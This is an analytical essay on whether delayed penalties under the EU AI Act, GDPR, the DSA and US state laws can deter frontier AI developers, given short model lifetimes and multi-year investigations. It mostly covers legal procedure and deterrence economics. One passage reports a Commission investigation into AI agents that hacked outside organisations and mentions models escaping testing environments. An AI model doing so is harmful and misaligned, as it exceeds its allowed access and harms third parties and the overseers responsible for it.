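# Can penalties imposed after the fact deter harm from AI models that are replaced every few months?

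## What is after-the-fact enforcement, and whom does it reach?

In after-the-fact (ex post) enforcement, regulators or courts investigate and penalise a breach or a harm once it has occurred, as when a competition authority fines a cartel. Before-the-fact (ex ante) regulation consists of duties or approvals that apply before a product reaches the market or causes harm, such as the requirement that a medicines agency approve a drug before anyone may sell it.

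The main laws on advanced artificial intelligence combine duties before release with penalties after the fact. Before releasing a model, the developer, the company that trains it and puts it on the market (the "provider" in EU law), must take steps such as assessing risks or publishing a safety report. But these laws don't require an official to approve the model. A developer that skips a duty faces a penalty only if an authority notices and can prove it.

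Proving a breach takes time, and AI models do not stay on the market for long. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, now release a new one about every two months and withdraw old ones after about a year. Replacement is the release of a newer model that takes over the older one's main role. The older model may stay available, and businesses that built software on it may keep using it. Retirement is the date the developer stops serving a model on a given product or platform. A developer can retire a model from its consumer app while business customers still use it through their own software, so a breach may continue well after replacement.

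### How a case runs

The EU's 2024 AI Act is a convenient example because its procedure is set out in detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

A case begins with a complaint or an incident. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about the model's developer through the channel that the European Commission describes in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with a developer can report a suspected breach through a whistleblower tool, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

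The AI Office usually talks to the developer before it demands anything. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these informal talks "a first tool of choice". If they do not settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and the deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office sent its first such requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

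If the developer's answers are insufficient, or if the concern is a large-scale danger that the Act calls a systemic risk, the AI Office may go beyond paperwork and evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access to the model and its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, also allows access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and to everything the developer's employees can access. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

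To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer gains the right to see the file only at this point. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission then takes its decision, and the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A penalty is final once it has survived appeal or the developer can no longer appeal it. From that day the Commission has five years to collect the money, and this period pauses if the Commission allows the developer time to pay or a court suspends payment.

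These rules set no deadline for finishing an investigation, but a limitation period applies. The Commission may fine a developer within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, within five years of the day it stopped. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count. If the breach was offering a deficient model, retiring the model would presumably end the conduct and start the five-year period, so the developer could still be fined years after its last customer had moved to a newer model.

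In the United States, by contrast, an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, has to sue for a penalty under the state laws described below. In a private lawsuit, the injured person sues, the parties exchange evidence, and the case ends in a settlement or in a judgment that the loser may appeal.

### What enforcement is for

Enforcement can deter breaches, stop harmful conduct, compensate the people harmed, punish the offender and establish what the law requires. Retiring the model affects some of these functions much more than others.

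Rapid model replacement most weakens enforcement meant to stop harmful conduct. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling a model that the developer has already retired achieves little, though that model has often stopped causing harm anyway. But if the developer trained its successor on similar data by similar methods, the new model may have the same fault, and the regulator may have to demonstrate it again. Some orders avoid this problem. For example, a developer that lacks a copyright policy can write one regardless of which model it is selling.

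In principle, an injured person can still claim compensation after a model is retired, because the claim is against the company. But the claimant may need to show how the model behaved, which is harder once nobody outside the company can run it. Regulatory fines do not replace compensation. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the part of the Act on fines for these developers, has no provision for paying victims.

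A developer can be fined for a model that is no longer in use, but fast replacement still affects the amount. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a developer whose model was on the market for ten months can argue for a smaller fine. However, the maximum fine depends on turnover "in the preceding financial year". If that means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fast-growing developer faces a higher maximum if it is fined later.

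A ruling on a retired model can still establish what the law requires if its reasoning is general enough. A finding about what a developer must test before any release will apply to the next model and to competitors' models, whereas a finding that one filter on one model was too weak will soon be outdated.

Deterrence means preventing a breach because the would-be offender expects a penalty. It has to influence the people who decide what to release and when, before the breach happens. They respond to the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, discounted for the time until payment. Taking the model off sale before payment is due does not by itself change that amount.

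Most of this unevenness arises because the measures reach different targets. A fine falls on the developer, which remains in business after a model is replaced and earns money from its successors, whereas an order to fix a model works only if the model is still in use. The objection that "the model will be gone by then" is therefore serious against such an order but weak against a fine. A critic of late fines has to argue from their delay, their size or the odds that the developer ever pays.

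### The main regimes

| Regime | Applies from | Who brings the case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | National data protection authorities | 4% of turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | August 2023 | European Commission | 6% of turnover |
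| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Private lawsuits | Already available | The injured person or company | Usually no fixed cap; depends on the loss proved |

The AI Act deliberately left a year between imposing duties on general-purpose models and enforcing them. Its clause on dates, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, brought in the duties in August 2025 but delayed the article on fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. At the present pace of retirement, many of those models will have left the market before then, and their developers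 will never have had to make them comply.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for failures over information and access, but Article 101 itself sets the same 3% ceiling for all four. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

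The same article compares that ceiling with those of two older EU laws, which allow higher penalties but apply to developers in fewer situations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies where a developer handles personal data, in training or in a chatbot's answers. Authorities in 27 countries enforce it, and Christoph argues that this division has slowed enforcement. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it matters to a developer mainly when its model runs inside one. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under this law into the social network X over the AI tool Grok.

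The American state laws set much lower maximum penalties. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its penalties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident (in most cases within 15 days), or departing from its own published safety framework. The statute does not list causing harm as a violation in itself. The maximum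 penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company covered, though penalties for several violations would add up.

SB 53 does suit fast replacement in one respect, because a developer cannot escape its duties by retiring a model. The company must have a safety framework that covers all its frontier models, and each new model needs its own transparency report on or before release.

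New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law more closely than its sponsors first intended. An amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

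The RAISE Act does not give private individuals a right to sue under it. They have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, product liability or copyright, and SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies intact. Because the state penalties are so small, private claims may well be the larger financial threat to a developer in the United States.

### What has to hold for a late penalty to deter

These penalties can influence a developer only if the rule covers the developer's conduct, which can be uncertain. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies at all to models that escape from a testing environment.

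The developer also has to think it likely that someone will find the breach and pursue it to the end. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Until the Commission imposes a first fine, developers can only guess how likely a penalty is.

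For a later penalty to deter harm, evidence of what the model did has to outlast the model. Even after the developer discounts the penalty for delay and the chance of escaping it, the penalty has to exceed what the developer gains by releasing a few weeks sooner or leaving out a safeguard. The developer also has to still exist and be able to pay. And the people who approve a release have to care about a loss the developer may suffer years later, when some of them will have left.

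## How do investigation times compare with the life of a model?

An order to fix or withdraw a model can help only if it arrives while the model is still in use, and how long that lasts depends on where the model is offered. A newer model may take over within two months, but the older one may remain available for several more months in a consumer app and for a year or longer on the developer platform, through which businesses use it in their own software.

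### The life of a model

The shortest measure of a model's life is the interval between releases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released five models in its Opus line between February and September 2026: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company may retire each current model. That date appears to be exactly a year after release, so we can use it to work out the gaps between releases. The gaps between successive Opus models were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 57. In the Fable line, which Anthropic started in June 2026, the two gaps so far have been 84 and 69 days.

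The older models stayed on the market after these releases. In early December 2026, customers could still use six Opus models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5. A regulator that opened a case about Opus 4.6 on the day its successor appeared would have had almost ten months before Anthropic could retire the model.

Consumer apps change models faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months later. It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, after about four months, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI automatically moved existing conversations to newer models.

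GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, with a short break, but by the end only 0.1% of users chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). A model can therefore remain in an app long after the period in which it does most of its good or harm.

Businesses get more time to switch. Anthropic served Opus 4.1 on its developer platform for 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 for 14. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the date GPT-5 will shut down for developers, 16 months after its release and ten months after it left ChatGPT. Specialised versions can be withdrawn sooner. OpenAI closed the chat version of GPT-5.1 to developers in July 2026, about eight months after release.

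Earlier models lasted longer. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, available for 22 months and Claude 3 Haiku for 25. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026, after 40 months. Anthropic has retired, or set a retirement date for, every model it released in 2025 except Haiku 4.5. Its pattern therefore can't be explained by the bias in lists of retired models, which can exaggerate such a trend because they include recent models only if those models were short-lived.

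Both companies announce retirements in advance, so a regulator will usually know how long it has. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models on the developer platform, unless "safety or compliance concerns" require it to move faster. But these dates do not cover every place where a model runs. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they sell through their own cloud services. OpenAI may let some customers keep using a model after its shutdown if they pay for dedicated capacity.

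### Why industry-wide counts overstate the problem

Counting every developer's releases together makes models look far more short-lived than they are. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models that seven developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases by any of the seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026. If that trend continued, a new flagship would appear every day by about 2029.

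But as Segreto points out, much of the fall comes from counting more companies. When seven or eight developers each release a model every month or two, their combined releases look almost continuous. The average gap between releases at Anthropic fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in 2026, and at OpenAI from 103 to 35. So releases have sped up, though much less than the industry figure suggests.

An investigation normally concerns one developer. When Google releases a model, OpenAI's models stay on sale and a case against OpenAI is no more out of date than before. The 8-day figure therefore has little bearing on whether a penalty comes too late. It is more relevant to a regulator's workload, since a fixed number of staff must monitor every developer at once.

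Even for one company, the result depends on what counts as a replacement. Segreto's figure for Anthropic is about half the gap between Opus models because the company runs several lines side by side. From February to November 2026, Anthropic released Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models on 12 dates, or about one every 25 days. But a new model in Haiku, the small and cheap line, does not replace Opus. The gap within one line is a better measure of replacement, so the comparisons below use the Opus average of 57 days, or just over six releases a year.

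### How long antitrust investigations take

Enforcement of the EU AI Act is too recent for any investigation to have finished. The longest record of comparable cases is in EU competition law, where the Commission follows much the same steps.

The European Commission took around four years on average from registering an antitrust case to ending it with a formal decision, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Commission’s EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020). Cartel investigations took more than four years on average, and several cases took up to eight. EU law sets tight deadlines for the Commission's merger reviews but none for its antitrust investigations. The AI Act also sets no deadlines for investigations.

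Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period in *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*. They measured how long the Commission took to reach 190 decisions under the antitrust rules in force since 2004. The median was 3.99 years, and a minority of very long cases pulled the average up to 4.54. A developer that released a flagship model every 57 days would release about 25 during a case of median length.

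The Commission took 5.66 years on average to prohibit an abuse of a dominant market position when the company did not settle or cooperate. Even when it accepted binding commitments from a company and closed the case without finding a breach, the decision took about four years.

Published figures probably differ partly because they use different starting points. Steppe and colleagues counted from the first complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier. They had considered counting from the formal opening of proceedings, but the Commission's competition department told them this would not reflect the true length of a case. PYMNTS cites a 2025 Commission study with lower averages, of 45 months for prohibitions and 26 months for commitments. The earlier starting point is better for comparing investigations with the life of a model, because the model is already on the market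 and ageing while officials decide whether to open a case.

Companies cause part of the delay. The European Court of Auditors found that some companies systematically asked for longer deadlines and answered requests for information four to eight months late, and sometimes as much as a year and a half late. Others drew out the proceedings by offering commitments that would not have solved the problem. An eight-month delay is modest in a four-year case about a lasting business practice, but it is two-thirds of the time that Opus 4.1 was available on Anthropic's developer platform. The Commission can fine AI developers for poor answers, but this will help only if it does so promptly.

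Steppe and colleagues also interviewed lawyers who advise companies on such cases. Of the 169 who commented on duration, two-thirds thought that proceedings took too long, and only 6% considered the length appropriate. About 8% worried that in fast-moving markets a decision might be out of date by the time the Commission took it. Some cited Microsoft, whose market and position had changed considerably by the time of the decisions against it. A few mentioned that data became hard to find and key staff left. These lawyers mostly represent the companies under investigation, but this does not obviously bias them on this point, since a company often gains from delay.

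### Data protection cases and the new deadlines

The GDPR set no overall deadline for investigations that involve several countries. These investigations have often taken years, according to McCann FitzGerald's briefing *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Italy's data protection authority began its case over ChatGPT in spring 2023 and fined OpenAI in November 2024. A court annulled the fine in March 2026.

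Other European authorities have been slower. Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in spring 2023, but by March 2026 none of their authorities had published a final decision about its launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). One possible reason is that OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which may have shifted responsibility for handling continuing breaches to the Irish authority.

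A new EU regulation will introduce deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations. According to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, the deadlines from 2 April 2027 will be 15 months for a normal investigation and 12 months for a simpler procedure. McCann FitzGerald adds that an authority can extend the 15 months by another 12 in particularly complex cases. The law firm Matheson notes that the rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

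The deadlines also cover only part of a case. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the 12 months in the simpler procedure start when the lead authority confirms that the case belongs to it and end with a draft decision, which comes before the final one.

Still, these limits are much closer to the life of a model than the antitrust averages are. An authority that meets the 15-month deadline will take about as long as OpenAI will have served GPT-5 to developers, but its decision will come too late for most users of a consumer app. An investigation of a leading AI developer also seems likely to qualify as complex, and the extension for complex cases raises the limit to 27 months, which is longer than Anthropic has kept any model on its own platform.

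### Digital Services Act cases

The most recent evidence of how fast the Commission works comes from its case against X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years later, for three breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X's paid "blue checkmark" misled people about which accounts were genuine, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted access to data.

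These breaches resemble those that the AI Office is likely to pursue first, because several of the AI Act's duties also concern transparency. Officials could see much of the evidence on the platform itself, yet the case took almost two years. The Commission had reached its preliminary findings by the summer of 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), so well over half of that time passed between then and the decision. Faster fact-finding alone would not have brought the fine forward much.

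The decision was the first finding of a breach under the Act (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*), but it settled only part of the investigation. The rest was still open in January 2026.

X then had to propose a plan for complying with the rules on advertisements and data access. The Commission approved the plan seven months after the fine (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026), an advisory board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall, and X received six months to carry it out. If X keeps to that timetable, it will comply in January 2027, more than three years after the case opened.

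A case against Meta has moved more slowly. In April 2024 the Commission began investigating whether the company does enough about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. It reached preliminary findings 31 months later, on 3 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the risk or take effective measures against it, and users saw the advertisements billions of times in the EU. Meta can now read the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. If this last stage takes as long as it did in X's case, the decision will come in spring 2028.

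Facebook and Instagram will almost certainly still exist in 2028. The Commission found that the risk of fraud had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's annual risk assessments, so an order to verify advertisers, for example, could still prevent a great deal of it. An AI developer might have replaced the model under investigation a dozen times or more by 2028. The slow pace of Digital Services Act cases therefore does more damage when they concern models, unless the Commission's order covers how the developer tests and documents all its models.

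The Commission opened an investigation of X's Grok in January 2026. If it moves at the same speed as the first X case, a decision will come around the beginning of 2028.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US national consumer protection agency, usually keeps an investigation confidential until it files a complaint or announces a settlement. The average length of its investigations is therefore hard to calculate, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases.

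The FTC can be quick compared with European regulators. It confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook's privacy practices and announced a $5 billion settlement 16 months later. A court approved the settlement in April 2020. But Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012, which gave the agency clear promises to enforce, and the company chose to settle.

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI became public in July 2023, when journalists obtained the agency's demand for information about ChatGPT. Two years later, the agency had announced neither a complaint nor a settlement. In that time, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3.

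### What appeals add

Appeals against the largest fines may last longer than the investigations. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, began investigating Amazon's targeted advertising in 2019, after a complaint in France. On 15 July 2021 it fined the company €746 million and ordered it to change its practices, with a further €746,000 for each day of delay. Amazon's first appeal failed on 18 March 2025, but a higher court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026 (Paperjam, 2026). The appeals took more than four and a half years, after an investigation of about two years.

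The higher court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but objected to how the CNPD had arrived at the fine. In December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an authority may impose a GDPR fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had not examined whether Amazon had done so. The higher court also criticised the CNPD for imposing a fine almost automatically, without weighing the alternatives. It sent the case back, and the CNPD may now decide on a new penalty.

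Delay can also create a risk unrelated to the product. The longer a case stays in court, the more likely the law is to change in the meantime and undo a decision that looked sound when the authority made it. AI law seems especially exposed to this risk because courts have hardly begun to interpret it.

Amazon changed its practices even though it has not had to pay a final fine. By the hearing in January 2026 it was asking users for consent, and the CNPD accepted that the new arrangements complied with the law. The CNPD (2026) states that its action brought Amazon's advertising into full compliance. An order can change a practice while the company is still appealing, provided that the practice still exists. Amazon was still running targeted advertising almost five years after the order, whereas no flagship model from 2021 remains in general use.

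Annulments like this are unusual, at least for the Commission. According to the European Court of Auditors, it fully or partly won between 72% and 95% of its competition cases in the EU courts each year from 2010 to 2019. For most companies, the main benefit of appealing is therefore probably time. In 2020, ten years after the Commission opened its case, Google was still appealing against a €2.4 billion fine over its shopping service, according to Sharecast's *EU fails to control Big Tech, claims auditor*. Google lost its final appeal in September 2024.

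X has also gone to court over its €120 million fine. The case is before the EU's General Court, and in September 2026 the US government applied to support X, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

### The two timescales side by side

The last two columns of the table show how many flagship models a developer would release during each case if it matched the Opus pace of one every 57 days. For open cases, the last column counts releases up to early December 2026 unless it gives another date.

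| Case | Opening | First order | Decision | Final outcome | Releases before decision | Releases before latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (EU antitrust) | Nov 2010 | June 2017 | June 2017: €2.4 billion fine | Sept 2024: court upheld fine | 42 | 88 |
| Facebook privacy (FTC) | March 2018 | April 2020 | July 2019: $5 billion settlement | April 2020: court approved settlement | 8 | 13 |
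| Amazon advertising (GDPR) | 2019 | July 2021 | July 2021: €746 million fine | None yet; court annulled fine in March 2026 | 10–16 | 40–46 (to March 2026) |
| ChatGPT in Italy (GDPR) | Spring 2023 | Spring 2023 | Nov 2024: €15 million fine | Court annulled fine in March 2026 | 10 | 19 |
| OpenAI inquiry (FTC) | July 2023 | None by July 2025 | None by July 2025 | None by July 2025 | – | 13 (to July 2025) |
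| X transparency (Digital Services Act) | Dec 2023 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025: €120 million fine | Appeal pending | 13 | 19 |
| Meta scam advertisements (Digital Services Act) | April 2024 | None | None; preliminary findings in Dec 2026 | None | – | 17 |

The release figures estimate how many models would come out during a case of the same length at today's pace, not how many came out at the time. For example, OpenAI released about five major models in the first two years of the FTC's inquiry, while the table gives 13. The estimate for Amazon is a range because the investigation began sometime in 2019.

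Suppose a regulator opens a case three months after the release of a model that lasts 12 months on the developer platform, as Opus 4.1 did. The regulator then has nine months before the model is retired. A data protection authority that takes the full 15 months allowed under the new rules will finish its draft decision six months after retirement. A case as long as the one against X will end more than a year after retirement, and an antitrust case of median length more than three years after. Italy's ChatGPT case is the only one in which an authority issued its first order within nine months, and that order was a temporary measure at the very start of the case.

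### How typical are these cases?

The cases in the table are famous, most of them because the sums were large and the companies fought back. Ordinary cases are probably shorter. A regulator that raises a problem informally may get a correction within weeks, and the exchange may never appear in any statistics. The AI Office intends to begin with informal talks, so part of its work should be much faster than the cases in the table.

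The official averages have the opposite fault in one respect, since they include only cases that ended in a decision. An investigation still open after six years does not raise the average, and neither do the many abandoned cases. *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Jurisprudence* (2025) found that over 20 years the Commission closed 20% of its formal investigations into abuse of dominance without a finding. In about half of those, it lacked sufficient evidence.

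For frontier developers, the contested cases are probably the better guide. These companies can afford long litigation, the law is new and leaves much to dispute, and a first ruling against one of them would affect all its later models. A small company that forgot to publish a document has much less reason to fight.

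## What does deterrence theory say about a penalty that comes late?

A fine imposed after a model has been replaced can still deter a breach if the developer expects the fine to cost more than the breach is worth. Economists have a standard way to calculate how large such a fine must be, and the calculation can easily include delay.

### How large the fine must be

The standard model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an American economist, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders who escape conviction keep the whole gain, and those whom a court convicts keep the gain minus the punishment. Let p be the chance of conviction, G the gain and F the fine. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a breach pays whenever

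G > p × F.

This condition has no term for delay. A developer that will pay in T years can use the money in the meantime. If it can earn an annual return of r, a fine of F in T years costs it only F / (1 + r)^T today. The smallest fine that removes the profit is therefore

F = (G / p) × (1 + r)^T.

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model a few weeks sooner. It estimates a 20% chance of paying a fine, and expects any payment to come three years later. Without the delay, the fine would have to be $500 million to offset the gain. With the delay, it would have to be about $666 million at a discount rate of 10%, which might suit a large, established company, or about $1.1 billion at a rate of 30%, which might suit a young company whose investors expect very high returns.

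A 20% chance that a developer pays a fine is not especially pessimistic, because several things have to happen first. If the chance is 60% that someone notices the breach, 60% that the regulator then opens a case, 70% that the case ends in a fine and 80% that the fine is upheld on appeal, the overall chance is about 20%.

The table gives the fine needed to cancel a gain of $100 million, in millions of dollars.

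| Chance of paying | No delay | 3 years at 10% | 3 years at 30% | 14 years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 133 | 220 | 380 |
| 50% | 200 | 266 | 439 | 760 |
| 20% | 500 | 666 | 1,099 | 1,899 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,331 | 2,197 | 3,797 |

A low chance of paying weakens deterrence much more than an ordinary delay does. If the chance falls from 100% to 20%, the fine needed to deter is five times as large. A delay would have to last 17 years to have that effect at a discount rate of 10%, or six years at 30%. Very long cases are the exception. Google's final appeal over its shopping service ended almost 14 years after the European Commission opened the case. A 14-year delay nearly quadruples the necessary fine at 10%, and at 30% it raises the fine in the example to almost $20 billion.

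A regulator should therefore usually spend money on finding more breaches before spending it on finishing cases faster. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 60% to 90% lowers the necessary fine from $666 million to about $440 million. Finishing the case a year earlier lowers it only to $605 million.

Delay can also reduce the chance that a company pays at all. Witnesses leave, data disappears, and a new court ruling can undo a decision that looked sound, as happened to Luxembourg's fine against Amazon. If the case has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, a 20% chance of paying falls to less than 15% after three years, and the fine needed to deter the company rises from $666 million to about $913 million. A regulator could make up for the discounting by adding interest from the date of the breach, but that would not make the case less likely to collapse.

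### Ceilings on fines

In Becker's model, a government can offset a low chance of conviction with a heavier punishment. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and impose very large fines on those who are convicted.

Laws on AI rule this out because they cap the fine. Under the EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover, and with the example's 20% chance of paying, three-year delay and 10% discount rate, a fine can cancel a gain of at most 0.45% of a year's turnover, or less than two days' revenue. Removing the delay would raise that limit to a little over two days' revenue. Raising the chance of paying to 80% instead would raise it to almost a week's.

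A developer could easily gain more than two days' revenue by releasing a model several weeks early. But the gain is smaller than the new model's sales, because many customers would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

The EU ceiling reaches the example's $666 million for a developer with a turnover of about $22 billion, and $1.1 billion for one with about $37 billion. Alphabet's ceiling, above €9 billion, is well past both. The American state laws deter much less. A $1 million penalty would cancel a gain of $1 million if it were certain and immediate, but on the example's assumptions it cancels only about $150,000. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused more on making developers liable for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

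If the EU ceiling depends on turnover in the year before the decision, it rises as a company grows. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $5 billion at the time of the breach and $20 billion three years later. Its maximum fine then rises from $150 million to $600 million. Even at a discount rate of 30% a year, a $600 million fine three years later is worth $273 million at the time of the breach, so the delay increases the developer's maximum loss. This helps deterrence only if the Commission is willing to use the higher ceiling, and it does not help if the ceiling depends on turnover in the year before the breach.

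Damages in private lawsuits usually have no cap, but these lawsuits have a similar weakness. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if victims succeed only some of the time, courts should set damages at the harm divided by the chance of success. For harm of $400 million and a one-in-five chance, damages should be $2 billion. If courts award only the actual loss, the developer expects to pay $80 million, or $60 million after discounting for a three-year delay. A breach that gained the developer $100 million would then be profitable, even though it did four times as much harm.

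Research on crime also supports the advice to put the odds of a penalty ahead of its size. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for the finding that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity. They infer that governments may do better to invest in detecting breaches by AI companies than to raise maximum penalties. Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by supposing that offenders like taking risks, which may not apply to a company with professional financial managers. But the ceilings on fines lead to the same advice, because once a fine has reached its legal maximum, a regulator can only raise the odds of a penalty.

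### Gains that a fine cannot take back

In a race, a developer that leads by a few weeks may gain more than a few weeks' sales, because businesses may build their software around its model and then stay with its successors. If the developer values its lead at $5 billion, the fine needed to deter it in the example rises to $33 billion, which is more than 3% of any company's turnover. The fine would also go into public funds, so it would not help the competitor that ran the test and released its model later.

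Fear of a disaster may not deter developers either. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy wins almost everything, but a failure ruins both. Waiting does not protect a player from ruin, because the rival's system may fail instead. The loss from ruin is therefore the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Under some conditions, both players rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this range of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the disaster becomes more severe.

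A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out. In Tan's model, it closes the suicide region when it reaches twice one player's loss from ruin, because both players suffer that loss. Making the winner share the prize can also close the region. But no developer could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a faulty system will cause a limited disaster or a final one. Even so, a developer cannot lose more than it owns in either case, so the threat may be much smaller than the model requires.

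The assumption that the winner takes everything also fits the present market poorly, since at least seven developers release flagship models. Tan discusses a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players can settle on safe development if they would lose more from failure than they would gain from being first. Unlike the players in Tan's model, they choose before the race has started. Tan's result is therefore a warning about a possible later stage of AI development, while the ordinary commercial lead is already a problem for fines.

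### Managers who have left

The company pays the fine, but individual managers decide to skip the test. If a fifth of a company's senior managers leave each year, only about half of those who approved a release will still be there three years later. To deter a manager who cares about the company's losses only while working there, the fine in the example would have to be $1.3 billion, about twice what it would take to deter the company itself.

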